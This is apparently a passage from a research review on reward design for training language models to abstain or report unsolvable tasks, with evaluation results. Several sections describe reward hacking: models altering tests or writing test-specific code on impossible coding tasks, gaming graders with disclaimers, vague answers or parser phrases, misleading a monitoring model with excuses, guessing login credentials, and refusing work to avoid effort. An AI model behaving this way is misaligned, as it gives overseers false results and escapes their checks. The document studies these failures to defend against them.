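$$\text{maximise } P(\text{correct}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{wrong}) \le b.$$

A common way to train towards such a goal is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*m* for a wrong answer, and to adjust *m* during training. The program raises *m* while the error rate is above *b* and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, while the rate is below *b*. The confidence threshold at any moment is *m*/(1 + *m*), by Kalai and colleagues' formula. The designer sets the limit on the error rate, and training adjusts the threshold to meet it. Such a limit may be easier to justify than a penalty picked in advance. A second limit, on false reports, could replace a fixed ρ.

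None of the abstention experiments described so far used a limit of this kind in training. Wei and colleagues' results with three different rewards for abstaining give a rough idea of its effect. On CRAG with retrieval, a limit of 20% would rule out the lowest reward and favour the middle one, which led to more correct answers than the highest.

The limit would not solve the other problems in this section. In groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO's division cancels *m* as it does any other penalty. If the model cannot reach the limit by answering more accurately, *m* will keep rising until the model abstains on almost everything. A model that meets the limit on the training tasks may also fail to meet it on harder ones.

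### The case for fewer components

Each additional component adds another weight, and its effect depends on the rest of the group. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, report that more elaborate rewards brought very little improvement. They trained small models to differentiate mathematical expressions. The basic reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The extended version added 0.2 for naming the correct rule of calculus, 0.3 for using the solutions of simpler subproblems and 0.1 for each correct intermediate step.

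The extended reward raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 78.6% to 79.6%. Presenting the problems from easy to hard instead of in random order raised it by 9.4 points.

The one-point gain is too small to measure reliably with 100 test problems, since the standard error is about four points (own calculation). The paper is also inconsistent about which reward produced which score. According to the text, the main experiments used the basic reward, whose training log ends at 79.6%, but the ablation table lists 79.6% as the extended reward's score. The true difference could be zero or somewhat larger than reported.

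Even a reliable result might not carry over to abstention. A reward for the correct answer indirectly encourages a model to name the right rule and complete correct steps, since both help it reach that answer, but it doesn't encourage the model to abstain. Every problem in the experiment had an answer, and Qasim and colleagues did not reward or measure refusals. In Abstain-R1, by contrast, removing the penalty for refusing answerable questions sharply increased over-refusal.

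Work on abstention provides better evidence for keeping the reward simple. TruthRL tested knowledge labels and extra rewards for reasoning on top of a reward that already distinguished correct answers, abstentions and errors, and neither improved its main score. A designer could reasonably start with one reward value for each kind of response and add another component only to address a measured failure.

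## How models exploit these rewards

A grading program can score only what it can observe, which is often just the final answer or the result of some tests. Reward hacking means earning reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, such as passing a test without doing the task. Researchers have observed it many times on coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Rewarding abstention and reports of unsolvability allows more kinds of reward hacking. A model can report tasks as unsolvable because of how they look, word a response so that it counts as both an answer and an abstention, or abstain to avoid long work. All three can be predicted from the rewards, but there is much less evidence that models learn them than there is for reward hacking on coding tasks.

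### Cheating when no honest response pays

A coding model usually earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests. If one of the tests is wrong, the model can earn the reward only by cheating, because a correct program fails and reporting the error earns nothing.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat in this situation. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two existing collections, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result, for example 5 where the task description requires 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so the same call would have to return both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test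 is flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

For SWE-bench, they kept an altered task only if both the original repair and an empty one failed its tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. They could not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which have no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 on 49%. Some models mostly changed the tests, while others also wrote code that behaved differently during testing. A few one-off passes may be honest mistakes, since a model could take the altered test as a correction to the description. That explanation doesn't apply when two tests contradict each other, so the results for conflicting tests are stronger evidence of cheating.

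The experiment tested models after training, so it doesn't show how they learned to cheat. But if a designer trained a model on such tasks with GRPO and rewarded passing, the training would quickly reinforce cheating. In a group of eight attempts where one passes by cheating and seven fail honestly, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38 (own calculation).

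#### What reduced the cheating

Zhong and colleagues tested several countermeasures and measured what each did to performance on the ordinary tasks.

| Countermeasure | Effect on cheating | Cost on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 from 92% to 1%; o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
| Hidden tests, SWE-bench | Near zero | Lower performance |
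| Read-only tests, SWE-bench | Stops changes to the tests but not other methods | Less than hiding the tests |
| One submission instead of up to ten, conflicting SWE-bench | Average from 38% to 33% | Pass rate from 83% to 80% |
| Option to flag the task, conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%; o3 from 49% to 12%; much less change for Claude Opus 4.1 | Small loss |

The prompt's effect depended heavily on the tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt, compared with 66% with a looser one.

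The option to flag a task matters most here because it lets a model report that the task is unsolvable. In the standard setup, a model that failed the tests was shown the results and had to try again. With the option, it could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to report the flaw. Ending the run early probably explains only a small part of the effect, since allowing only one submission reduced cheating by five points on average. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that tasks were infeasible, but the option reduced cheating almost as much in its older model o3.

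A training reward that gives 1 for both a flag and a pass would encourage cheating on an impossible task as much as flagging it. In a group with one cheat, one flag and six honest failures, the cheat and the flag would both have an advantage of 1.73. A designer who makes the task impossible on purpose knows that every pass is a cheat and can give it a reward of −1. In the same group, the flag's advantage is then +2, the cheat's −2 and each failure's 0 (own calculation).

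This would require building impossible tasks and penalising the model for flagging ordinary ones. It would not catch cheating on tasks whose tests are broken by accident. Zhong and colleagues did not train models on their tasks, so they did not test how well this approach works.

#### Newer models

Anthropic tests its models on impossible coding tasks. The figures below are the percentages of tasks on which each model cheated, with an ordinary prompt and with one that discourages cheating. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, and the Opus 4.7 figures come from the technology site All Things How. Both sources give the same figures for Opus 4.6.

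| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 45.0 | 12.5 |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default but responded far better to the instruction. All six figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if Anthropic had scored 40 tasks once each. The standard error would then be about eight points, enough to explain the lower default rate of Mythos Preview but not the fall from 45% to 12.5% (own calculation). Such figures can also change after publication, as when Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 more than three months after releasing them.

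Instructions may not help on every kind of task. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, the prompt against cheating lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but *Reward Hacking* reports that Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Anthropic's later reports describe improvement on related measures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed on September 1, reports that the model successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. Neither measure is comparable with the percentages in the table.

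Anthropic also observed an exploit spreading during the training of Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related behaviour then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. This approach takes work and loses training tasks, and whether it was enough will only become clear from later models.

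### Reports based on surface cues

UnsolvableRL rewards a model for answering "unsolvable" whenever the task has that label. The model can earn this reward by finding the contradiction, or by recognising a pattern left by the program that generated the task.

In one example from Peng and colleagues, the task is to find *Q* + *R*, where *Q* and *R* are the quotient and remainder when *N* is divided by 1,000. *N* is the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694, so *Q* is 5, *R* is 694 and the answer would be 699. But the problem is unsolvable because an added condition requires *N* and *Q* + *R* to leave the same remainder when divided by 7, and they leave 3 and 6, respectively.

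A model can discover that the problem is unsolvable by working through it and checking the condition. It could also notice that the condition serves no purpose and report the problem as unsolvable without calculating anything.

#### What pairing can and cannot remove

The usual defence is to pair each unsolvable task with a solvable one that differs as little as possible. If a cue appears only in unsolvable tasks, a model that reports every task with the cue as unsolvable earns 1 each time. If each of these tasks has a solvable twin with the same cue, the average reward falls to 0.25 with a false-unsolvable penalty of −0.5, and to 0 with a penalty of −1 (own calculation). With the smaller penalty, a model that solves few tasks might still earn less than 0.25 by guessing, so pairing does not remove the incentive to report every task as unsolvable.

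Pairing fails when a model can recognize the unsolvable version from the edit itself. Deleting the added condition from the example would produce a solvable twin, but then only the unsolvable version would have an unnecessary condition. A better twin would include a harmless one, for instance that *N* and *Q* + *R* + 4 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. This is true, so the answer is still 699 (own example). Similarly, a designer who blocks the only route through a maze could add a wall to the solvable twin that leaves a route open. Every pair then needs a second edit, which also has to be checked.

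UnsolvableQA's mathematics problems contain a stronger potential cue, because the competition's problem-setters wrote the solvable ones and DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote the unsolvable ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner was told to preserve the style of the originals, but a model that could still recognise the writer could identify unsolvable problems without looking for contradictions. Qwen3-4B apparently did not learn to do this reliably, because after training it reported only 40.4% of the unsolvable competition problems in the test set.

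#### Evidence for and against cues

Peng and colleagues used fixed templates for the training prompts and more varied wording for the test prompts. High test scores therefore suggest that the models did not depend on the exact wording of the template. But the same generators produced the puzzles in both sets, so the models may still have relied on cues in the puzzles themselves.

The 8-Puzzle, which was not in the training set, is a harder test. A player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid to reach a target arrangement. Swapping any two tiles makes a solvable starting position unsolvable without leaving a visible defect (own example). Qwen3-4B identified none of the unsolvable positions before UnsolvableRL and 15.8% after it. By contrast, it identified 94.5% of the networks without a Hamiltonian cycle, all of which contain one of the generator's standard defects.

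One would expect this gap from a model that had learned to look for particular defects. However, the 8-Puzzle may simply be too hard for the model, since it solved only 26.4% of the solvable positions.

Peng and colleagues conclude from three written solutions that models trained with their method do not rely on simple heuristics. The solutions contain real reasoning, including the calculation for 5694, but they come from DeepSeek-V3.2-R, a comparison model in the paper's results. They are therefore little evidence about the Qwen and Llama models that the method trained.

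In Abstain-R1, the model trained without the imitation stage refused most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones, but it rarely gave a correct reason. This could mean that it relied on surface cues to tell the questions apart, or only that it had never learned to explain its refusals.

Rewarding a model for explaining why a task is unsolvable, as well as for reporting that it is, makes cues less useful, because the wording of a question rarely reveals which fact is missing. This requires a second model to check the explanations, and that model makes mistakes. In the Abstain-R1 experiments, the explanations improved slightly, but the experiments did not test whether the model relied less on cues.

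### Responses that exploit the grader

A response can combine an answer with a disclaimer, such as "58, although I may be wrong", and the designer has to decide how the program scores it. The table compares three scoring rules under TruthRL's rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer (own calculation).

| How the program scores an answer with a disclaimer | Average reward, 30% chance of being right | Average reward, 80% chance of being right |
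|---|---|---|
| Always as an answer | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always as an abstention | 0 | 0 |
| As an answer if it is right, otherwise as an abstention | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Under the last rule, a model does best by adding a disclaimer to its answer whenever it is less than certain, because the disclaimer removes the penalty for being wrong. A designer probably wouldn't write this rule deliberately, but a language model acting as judge might apply it by giving credit for any correct answer and treating admitted doubt leniently.

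Scoring every disclaimer as an abstention creates a different problem, because it rewards a model for hiding its doubts once it is more than 50% sure. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports that the model gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. This could have many causes, but a grading rule that penalises disclaimers would make it worse.

The safest choice is to score a response with a disclaimer as an ordinary answer. The disclaimer then has no effect on the reward, but training also does not teach the model to express doubt. UnsolvableRL works this way if its program reads only the final answer field.

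Vague answers create a similar problem. If a question asks for a year and the response is "the late nineteenth century", a judge might accept it as correct. Suppose the judge accepts a share *v* of vague answers. If it scores the rest as abstentions, a vague answer earns *v* on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *v* is above zero. If it scores the rest as wrong, the average is 2*v* − 1, which is better than abstaining only when *v* is above one half (own calculation). The judge's instructions should therefore specify how precise an answer must be and treat anything less precise as wrong, although this will sometimes penalise an honest partial answer.

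#### Parser errors

Simple programs can also misclassify a response. Under the UnsolvableRL prompt, a model abstains by writing "Beyond my capabilities" in the final answer field. But Peng and colleagues say that the program gives the abstention reward to any response containing the phrase. If the program searched the whole response, a model could earn that reward by mentioning the phrase in its reasoning and still give an answer.

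If the program then added both rewards, a model could gain by including the phrase. With λ = 1, a target accuracy of 1 and a group accuracy of 0.25, the abstention reward is 0.75, so the phrase would raise the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to 0.75 and for a correct one from 1 to 1.75 (own calculation). Peng and colleagues do not report that this happened, and they say that the program extracts fixed output formats, which suggests that it may check only the final field.

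A designer can close this loophole by accepting exactly one final field, containing either an answer or one of two fixed phrases, and scoring everything else as wrong. The program will then reject some honest responses that use the wrong format. An overly strict checker can also teach a model to abstain on almost everything, as happened in one TruthRL experiment.

#### Persuading a judge

Direct evidence shows that a language model's explanation can mislead another language model. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 records of cheating and asked them to detect it. The two models detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks. On the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%.

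In one case that Opus 4 missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from preferring outdated setting names. The model kept the preference, which passed the altered test, and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

A designer could use such a monitor in training and give −1 for a detected cheat, 0 for an honest failure and +1 for an undetected cheat. If the monitor catches a share *d* of cheats, the average reward for cheating is 1 − 2*d*. That is 0.16 at 42% detection, which is still better than failing honestly, and −0.30 at 65% (own calculation). Training would also reinforce whichever excuses got past the monitor, so detection might get worse. Zhong and colleagues tested detection but did not train models against the monitors.

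Recent models often consider how a program or person will grade them, even when the prompt does not mention grading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did so in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and that the rate did not rise much during training. Anthropic does not think most of these cases involve exploiting the grader. In Opus 4.8, it found that reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour. Such reasoning could still help a model find loopholes in a reward for abstention.

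### Abstaining to avoid long work

A length penalty in the reward creates an incentive to give up, because an abstention can take one sentence while a solution may take thousands of tokens. Suppose a designer uses TruthRL's rewards and subtracts 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens. If an abstention takes 200 tokens, the confidence needed to answer rises from 50% to 60% for a solution of 10,000 tokens and to 80% for one of 30,000 (own calculation). In the 30,000-token case, the model would get a higher reward by abstaining on a problem it could solve 75% of the time.

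UnsolvableRL has no such penalty, and Peng and colleagues report that average response length tended to rise during training for both Qwen models. They attribute this to more thorough reasoning about whether a task is solvable. The prompt also tells the model to abstain only if it is still confused after prolonged reasoning.

This is evidence against a general tendency to give up early, but it is only weak evidence about abstentions, because the average covers all responses and the final 4-billion-parameter model abstained on only 6.87% of tasks. Even if every abstention had shrunk from the average length to almost nothing, the overall average would have fallen by only about 7% (own calculation), which longer solutions could easily hide. Measuring the length of abstentions separately, before and after training, would show whether they became shorter.

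In the flagging experiment, a flag ended the run immediately, so a model trying to avoid work could have flagged every task. Zhong and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks, so the models rarely flagged tasks they could have completed. But they had not trained these models with a reward for flagging, and such training might change this behavior.

Whether a short refusal is avoidance depends on whether the model could have solved the task. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified missing information early but continued anyway, so stopping sooner would have been better.

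UnsolvableRL and KARL partly prevent this, because an abstention earns little or even loses reward when other responses in the group solve the task. This works less well when many responses abstain together, since fewer are left that could solve it. A designer could require four of the twelve responses to attempt the task and use only those to estimate its difficulty. On a task with a 50% pass rate, all four would fail only about 6% of the time (own calculation). But the model could then no longer learn when to abstain from those four responses, a third of the group. The UnsolvableRL and KARL studies did not test this change.

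Requiring a minimum length before an abstention can earn a reward would be simpler, but a model could meet that requirement by writing filler.

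## Measuring success and transfer to new tasks

Any score for these models has to assign a value to abstention, just as a reward does. Researchers have chosen different values, so the same responses can place a model first on one score and last on another.

### What each score rewards

Peng and colleagues report the share of solvable tasks that a model solves, the share of unsolvable tasks that it reports as unsolvable, and the mean of the two. An abstention adds nothing to any of these, so they also add the abstention rate to the mean. Wei and colleagues use accuracy minus errors, which is the default setting of a weighted score in which the value of an abstention depends on how people will use the model.

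Gao and colleagues' Rely score is harder to interpret, but its formula can be simplified. With *T* for the share of correct answers and *U* for the share of abstentions, it equals

$$T+U(1-U),$$

because correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 1 (own calculation). The next table compares the scores.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
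| Mean of solved and correctly reported | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same mean plus abstentions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Accuracy minus errors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rely | 1 | 0 | 1 − *U* | 0 |

Adding the abstention rate to the mean can hide a large improvement. Before training, Llama3-8B-Distill had a mean of 25.2 and abstained 34.5% of the time, for a total of 59.7. An intermediate version trained with UnsolvableRL had a mean of 43.2 but abstained only 7.3% of the time, so its total was lower, at 50.5.

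Under Rely, turning a wrong answer into an abstention raises the score while the model abstains on less than half of the questions, and lowers it after that. The ternary Qwen2.5-7B model abstained on 83% of NaturalQuestions and scored 26.0. If it had abstained on only 50% and answered another 33% wrongly, its score would have risen to 36.9 (own calculation). Rely therefore scores some wrong answers above abstentions when most of a test's questions are beyond the model's ability.

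### One set of results, four winners

Which training method looks best for Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions depends on the score used. The table includes R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces the answers it was unsure of. All figures are percentages or points, and all except those for correct answers and Rely were calculated for this report from Gao and colleagues' results.

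| Training | Correct | Accuracy minus errors | Rely | Correct or abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | −21.5 | 44.9 | 55.5 | 34.1 |
| Correct answers only | 37.0 | −26.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| R-Tuning | 9.3 | 6.0 | 20.3 | 96.7 | 73.8 |
| Ternary reward | 11.9 | 6.8 | 26.0 | 94.9 | 70.0 |
| KARL | 26.3 | 2.1 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 52.1 |

Training for correct answers alone does best on accuracy, the ternary reward on accuracy minus errors, KARL on Rely, and R-Tuning on the last two measures. KARL is better than the ternary reward if a wrong answer does less than about 75% as much harm as a correct answer does good, and worse if it does more (own calculation).

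Accuracy on the answered questions can be plotted against coverage, the share of questions answered, without first deciding how to weigh wrong answers against abstentions. A model that states a probability gives a curve, since moving the cutoff changes how many answers it withholds, while a model trained to say "I don't know" gives a single point. Neither KARL (52.1% accuracy at 50.5% coverage) nor the ternary model (70.0% at 17.0%) is better on both measures.

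The points can still show whether KARL is better or only answers more questions. Suppose someone used the ternary model on a random 60% of the questions and the model trained for correct answers on the rest. This mixture would answer as many questions as KARL but get 22.0% of all questions right, compared with KARL's 26.3%. KARL beats such a mixture for both models on NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, BioASQ and ARC-Challenge, by 0.7 to 7.2 percentage points (own calculation). This is stronger evidence for KARL than its Rely scores, because it compares methods at the same coverage.

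How KARL compares with the ternary reward still depends on how well Gao and colleagues reproduced that reward. Wei and colleagues' ternary version of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on NaturalQuestions without retrieval, answered 23.5% correctly and 25.0% wrongly, so it abstained on about 51.5%, compared with 83% in the reproduction. Its Rely score would be 48.5 and its accuracy minus errors about −1.5 (own calculation). KARL would then lead on both scores, but by only about three points on Rely instead of 25. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different training questions and prompts. Even the untrained model abstained on about 12% of the questions in one paper and 32.5% in the other.

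All these scores also depend on how a program sorts the responses. Gao and colleagues first search for phrases such as "I don't know" and have a language model sort only the rest. They had found that when the language model sorted all the responses, training encouraged ambiguous ones, which could count as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they did not. Searching for phrases removes that advantage, but it counts a response as an abstention even if it also gives an answer. In one example, the ternary model wrote that a chicken population would likely increase but that it did not know the exact outcome, and the program recorded an abstention.

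### The share of unsolvable tasks in a test

About half of UnsolvableQA's test tasks are unsolvable, and the mean weights solvable and unsolvable tasks equally. In most uses, the share of unsolvable tasks is probably much lower. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained for 120 steps, would either solve a task or correctly report it as unsolvable on tests with different shares of unsolvable tasks (own calculation from Peng and colleagues' results).

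| Training | No unsolvable tasks | 20% unsolvable | 50% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks only, with the penalty for false reports | 65.2 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Both kinds, with the penalty | 62.6 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| Both kinds, without the penalty | 60.6 | 65.4 | 72.7 |

The version trained only on solvable tasks is best when fewer than about 6.5% of the test tasks are unsolvable. The version with the penalty is best from there up to about 38%, and the version without it is best above that. The differences between the last two versions are small enough that they could be due to chance.

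The version that reports the fewest tasks as unsolvable would therefore score highest on a standard accuracy test, in which every task has an answer. The same is true of Qwen3-1.7B, where the version with capability collapse solved 26.5% of the solvable tasks and the finished UnsolvableRL model solved 25.5%. The finished model would score higher only if more than about 1.4% of the tasks in the test were unsolvable (own calculation).

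Publishing the two rates separately solves this problem, because readers can apply the share that fits their own use.

### Transfer to new puzzles

Peng and colleagues tested their models on two kinds of puzzle that were not in training: the 8-Puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, and Zebra Logic, in which the solver uses clues to match attributes to people or houses. The figures are percentages before and after UnsolvableRL.

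| Model and puzzle | Solvable, solved | Unsolvable, reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Zebra Logic | 2.0 → 8.8 | 69.0 → 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8-Puzzle | 21.6 → 26.4 | 0.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Zebra Logic | 9.0 → 5.3 | 36.0 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-Puzzle | 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 |

The paper concludes that the ability to verify solvability transfers to unseen tasks. Qwen3-4B's rise from 69.0% to 87.0% on Zebra Logic is not strong evidence for this, because the model solved only 8.8% of the solvable puzzles. A model could match both figures by calling 87% of all the puzzles unsolvable, without any ability to tell them apart. The smaller model solved fewer puzzles after training and reported more of them as unsolvable, which would also happen if training had only made it more likely to call any puzzle unsolvable.

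The published rates give a lower bound on how well a model separates solvable from unsolvable tasks. A response that solves a task cannot also call it unsolvable, so the rate of false reports on solvable tasks is at most 100% minus the share solved. Subtracting this maximum from the rate of correct reports on unsolvable tasks gives the smallest possible gap between the two rates (own calculation).

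| Model after UnsolvableRL | Test | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | UnsolvableQA | 56.9 points |
| Llama3-8B-Distill | UnsolvableQA | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | UnsolvableQA | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Zebra Logic | −4.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 8-Puzzle | −57.8 points |

Qwen3-4B clearly learned to separate solvable from unsolvable tasks of the kinds it trained on. The solve and report rates give a minimum for the gap between how often a model calls unsolvable and solvable tasks unsolvable. If that minimum is near or below zero, the two rates cannot show whether the model learned to separate them. DeepSeek-V3.2-R, a much larger reasoning model, solved 94.5% of the solvable Zebra puzzles and reported 91.0% of the unsolvable ones, so its gap is at least 85.5 points.

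The 8-Puzzle result is less ambiguous, since Qwen3-4B still missed 84% of the unsolvable positions after training.

### Transfer from facts to reasoning

Gao and colleagues used only NaturalQuestions to teach KARL's models to abstain, then tested them on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ), multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table also gives the share of each model's failures that were abstentions (own calculation), to compare how far abstaining carried over. A failure is any question the model did not answer correctly. Each cell gives percentages before and after training.

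| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, failures abstained | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, failures abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7 → 42.7 | 10 → 71 | 23.0 → 26.3 | 42 → 67 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 → 67.9 | 5 → 73 | 49.7 → 51.7 | 34 → 64 |
| BioASQ | 55.8 → 57.7 | 1 → 78 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 38 → 62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7 → 80.0 | 2 → 46 | 88.0 → 87.2 | 8 → 18 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.3 → 62.5 | 6 → 30 | 67.5 → 67.8 | 18 → 23 |
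| GSM8K | 83.7 → 86.1 | 3 → 9 | 89.1 → 90.4 | 5 → 4 |

Abstention transferred almost completely to other factual questions, even biomedical ones. The untrained Llama model answered 43.9% of the BioASQ questions wrongly, and training with KARL cut this to 9.5% while slightly raising accuracy.

Much less of it transferred to reasoning. On GSM8K, KARL made fewer errors mainly because it got more answers right, and both models still gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on over 90% of the problems they failed to solve. Recognising an unfamiliar fact may be easier than anticipating a mistake in a calculation. The test format also differed from training, because the models trained on short answers without written reasoning, while the prompts for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard encouraged them to reason first.

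Gao and colleagues say that KARL maintains or improves accuracy on reasoning tasks. This holds except for Llama on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy fell by 1.8 points. With the ternary reward, it fell by 10.9 points. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with KARL withheld about 9 more answers per hundred questions, and about 20% of those would have been right. The model trained with the ternary reward withheld 26 more, and about 42% of those would have been right (own calculation).

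### Broader tests and recent frontier models

AbstentionBench is much broader than UnsolvableQA or the tests used to evaluate KARL. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on it and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining.

OpenAI's later figure of 53% for GPT-5, only nine points above o3, is consistent with this. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested their models on AbstentionBench, so it is unclear whether their methods help with such a wide range of flawed questions.

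Peng and colleagues directly compared large models on unsolvable tasks. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2-R and GPT-5.1 at its low reasoning setting, all without additional training. The table gives their latest figures as percentages.

| Model | All solvable tasks, solved | All unsolvable tasks, reported | Solvable AIME, solved | Unsolvable AIME, reported | Abstained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
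| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.0 | 21.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-R | 88.4 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 40.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 45.9 | 66.6 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with UnsolvableRL | 69.4 | 87.5 | 69.6 | 40.4 | 6.9 |

Models that were better at solving puzzles were usually also better at noticing when a puzzle had no solution, but this did not hold for AIME mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly every solvable AIME problem but reported only about a fifth of the unsolvable ones as unsolvable, and it never abstained on any of them. A strong model can check every combination to confirm that four numbers cannot make 24, but in a competition problem it may reach a plausible answer before it finds the contradiction, or assume that the problem contains a misprint.

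Qwen3-4B had the highest overall rate of correct reports, but it had trained on puzzles from the same generators. The low setting restricts how much GPT-5.1 reasons, so its results are weak evidence of its best performance. Errors in DeepSeek-Reasoner's labels may also have lowered the AIME figures.

All three large models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In July 2026, Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 5 gave many confident answers when unsure, which suggests that the problem persists. Newer models also still cheated on some impossible coding tasks. Neither result includes a rate that can be compared with those in the table.

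### How firm the UnsolvableRL results are

The figure for unsolvable AIME problems has changed a great deal between versions of the paper. The first version gave 85.0% for the fully trained Qwen3-4B, but the average in the same table implied about 62%. A revised set of results gave 62.2%, and the latest set gives 40.4%. The other models' figures also changed in the latest set.

| Model | Unsolvable AIME reported, earlier revised results | Latest results |
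|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-R | 63.8 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 25.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, after UnsolvableRL | 62.2 | 40.4 |

These models' results on solvable AIME problems and on the puzzles stayed the same. The latest version describes a manual check of the test set, but Peng and colleagues do not explain the lower scores.

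The revision weakens the main result but does not overturn it. Training still raised Qwen3-4B's rate of correct reports on AIME, but by 25.6 points instead of 36.9. In the revised results, its overall rate fell from 90.7% to 87.5%, so the claim of "near-perfect" detection above 90% depends on the earlier figures. DeepSeek-V3.2-R's lead over GPT-5.1 also disappeared, which shows how easily a change in a small set of mathematics problems can alter a ranking.

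The test set also grew from 699 tasks in the paper's first version to 899 in the revised one, a difference equal to the 200 hard mazes in the revised set. The trained Qwen3-1.7B solved 8.6% of the solvable mazes in the first version but none, easy or hard, in the revised results. The comparison with TruthRL uses an UnsolvableRL model trained on both solvable and unsolvable tasks in one version of the text, and one trained only on solvable tasks in another.

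Apart from the mazes, each test set has only about 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable tasks. With 47 unsolvable AIME problems, the standard error of a score near 40% is up to seven percentage points (own calculation), so the latest results are too imprecise to rank Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-V3.2-R and GPT-5.1 on these problems. Peng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each AIME problem and four to each puzzle. This reduces the noise from random variation between responses, but it cannot correct for an unusual selection of problems or an unusual training run, and they trained each main model only once.

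The three trained models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. All three improved overall, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Llama3-8B-Distill's mean rose from 25.2 to 55.1, but the improvement was uneven across tasks. Its rate of correct reports rose from 2% to 100% on networks without a Hamiltonian cycle, but fell from 48% to 22% on Game24 and from 52% to 35% on hard mazes, even though the training mixture included unsolvable tasks of both these kinds.
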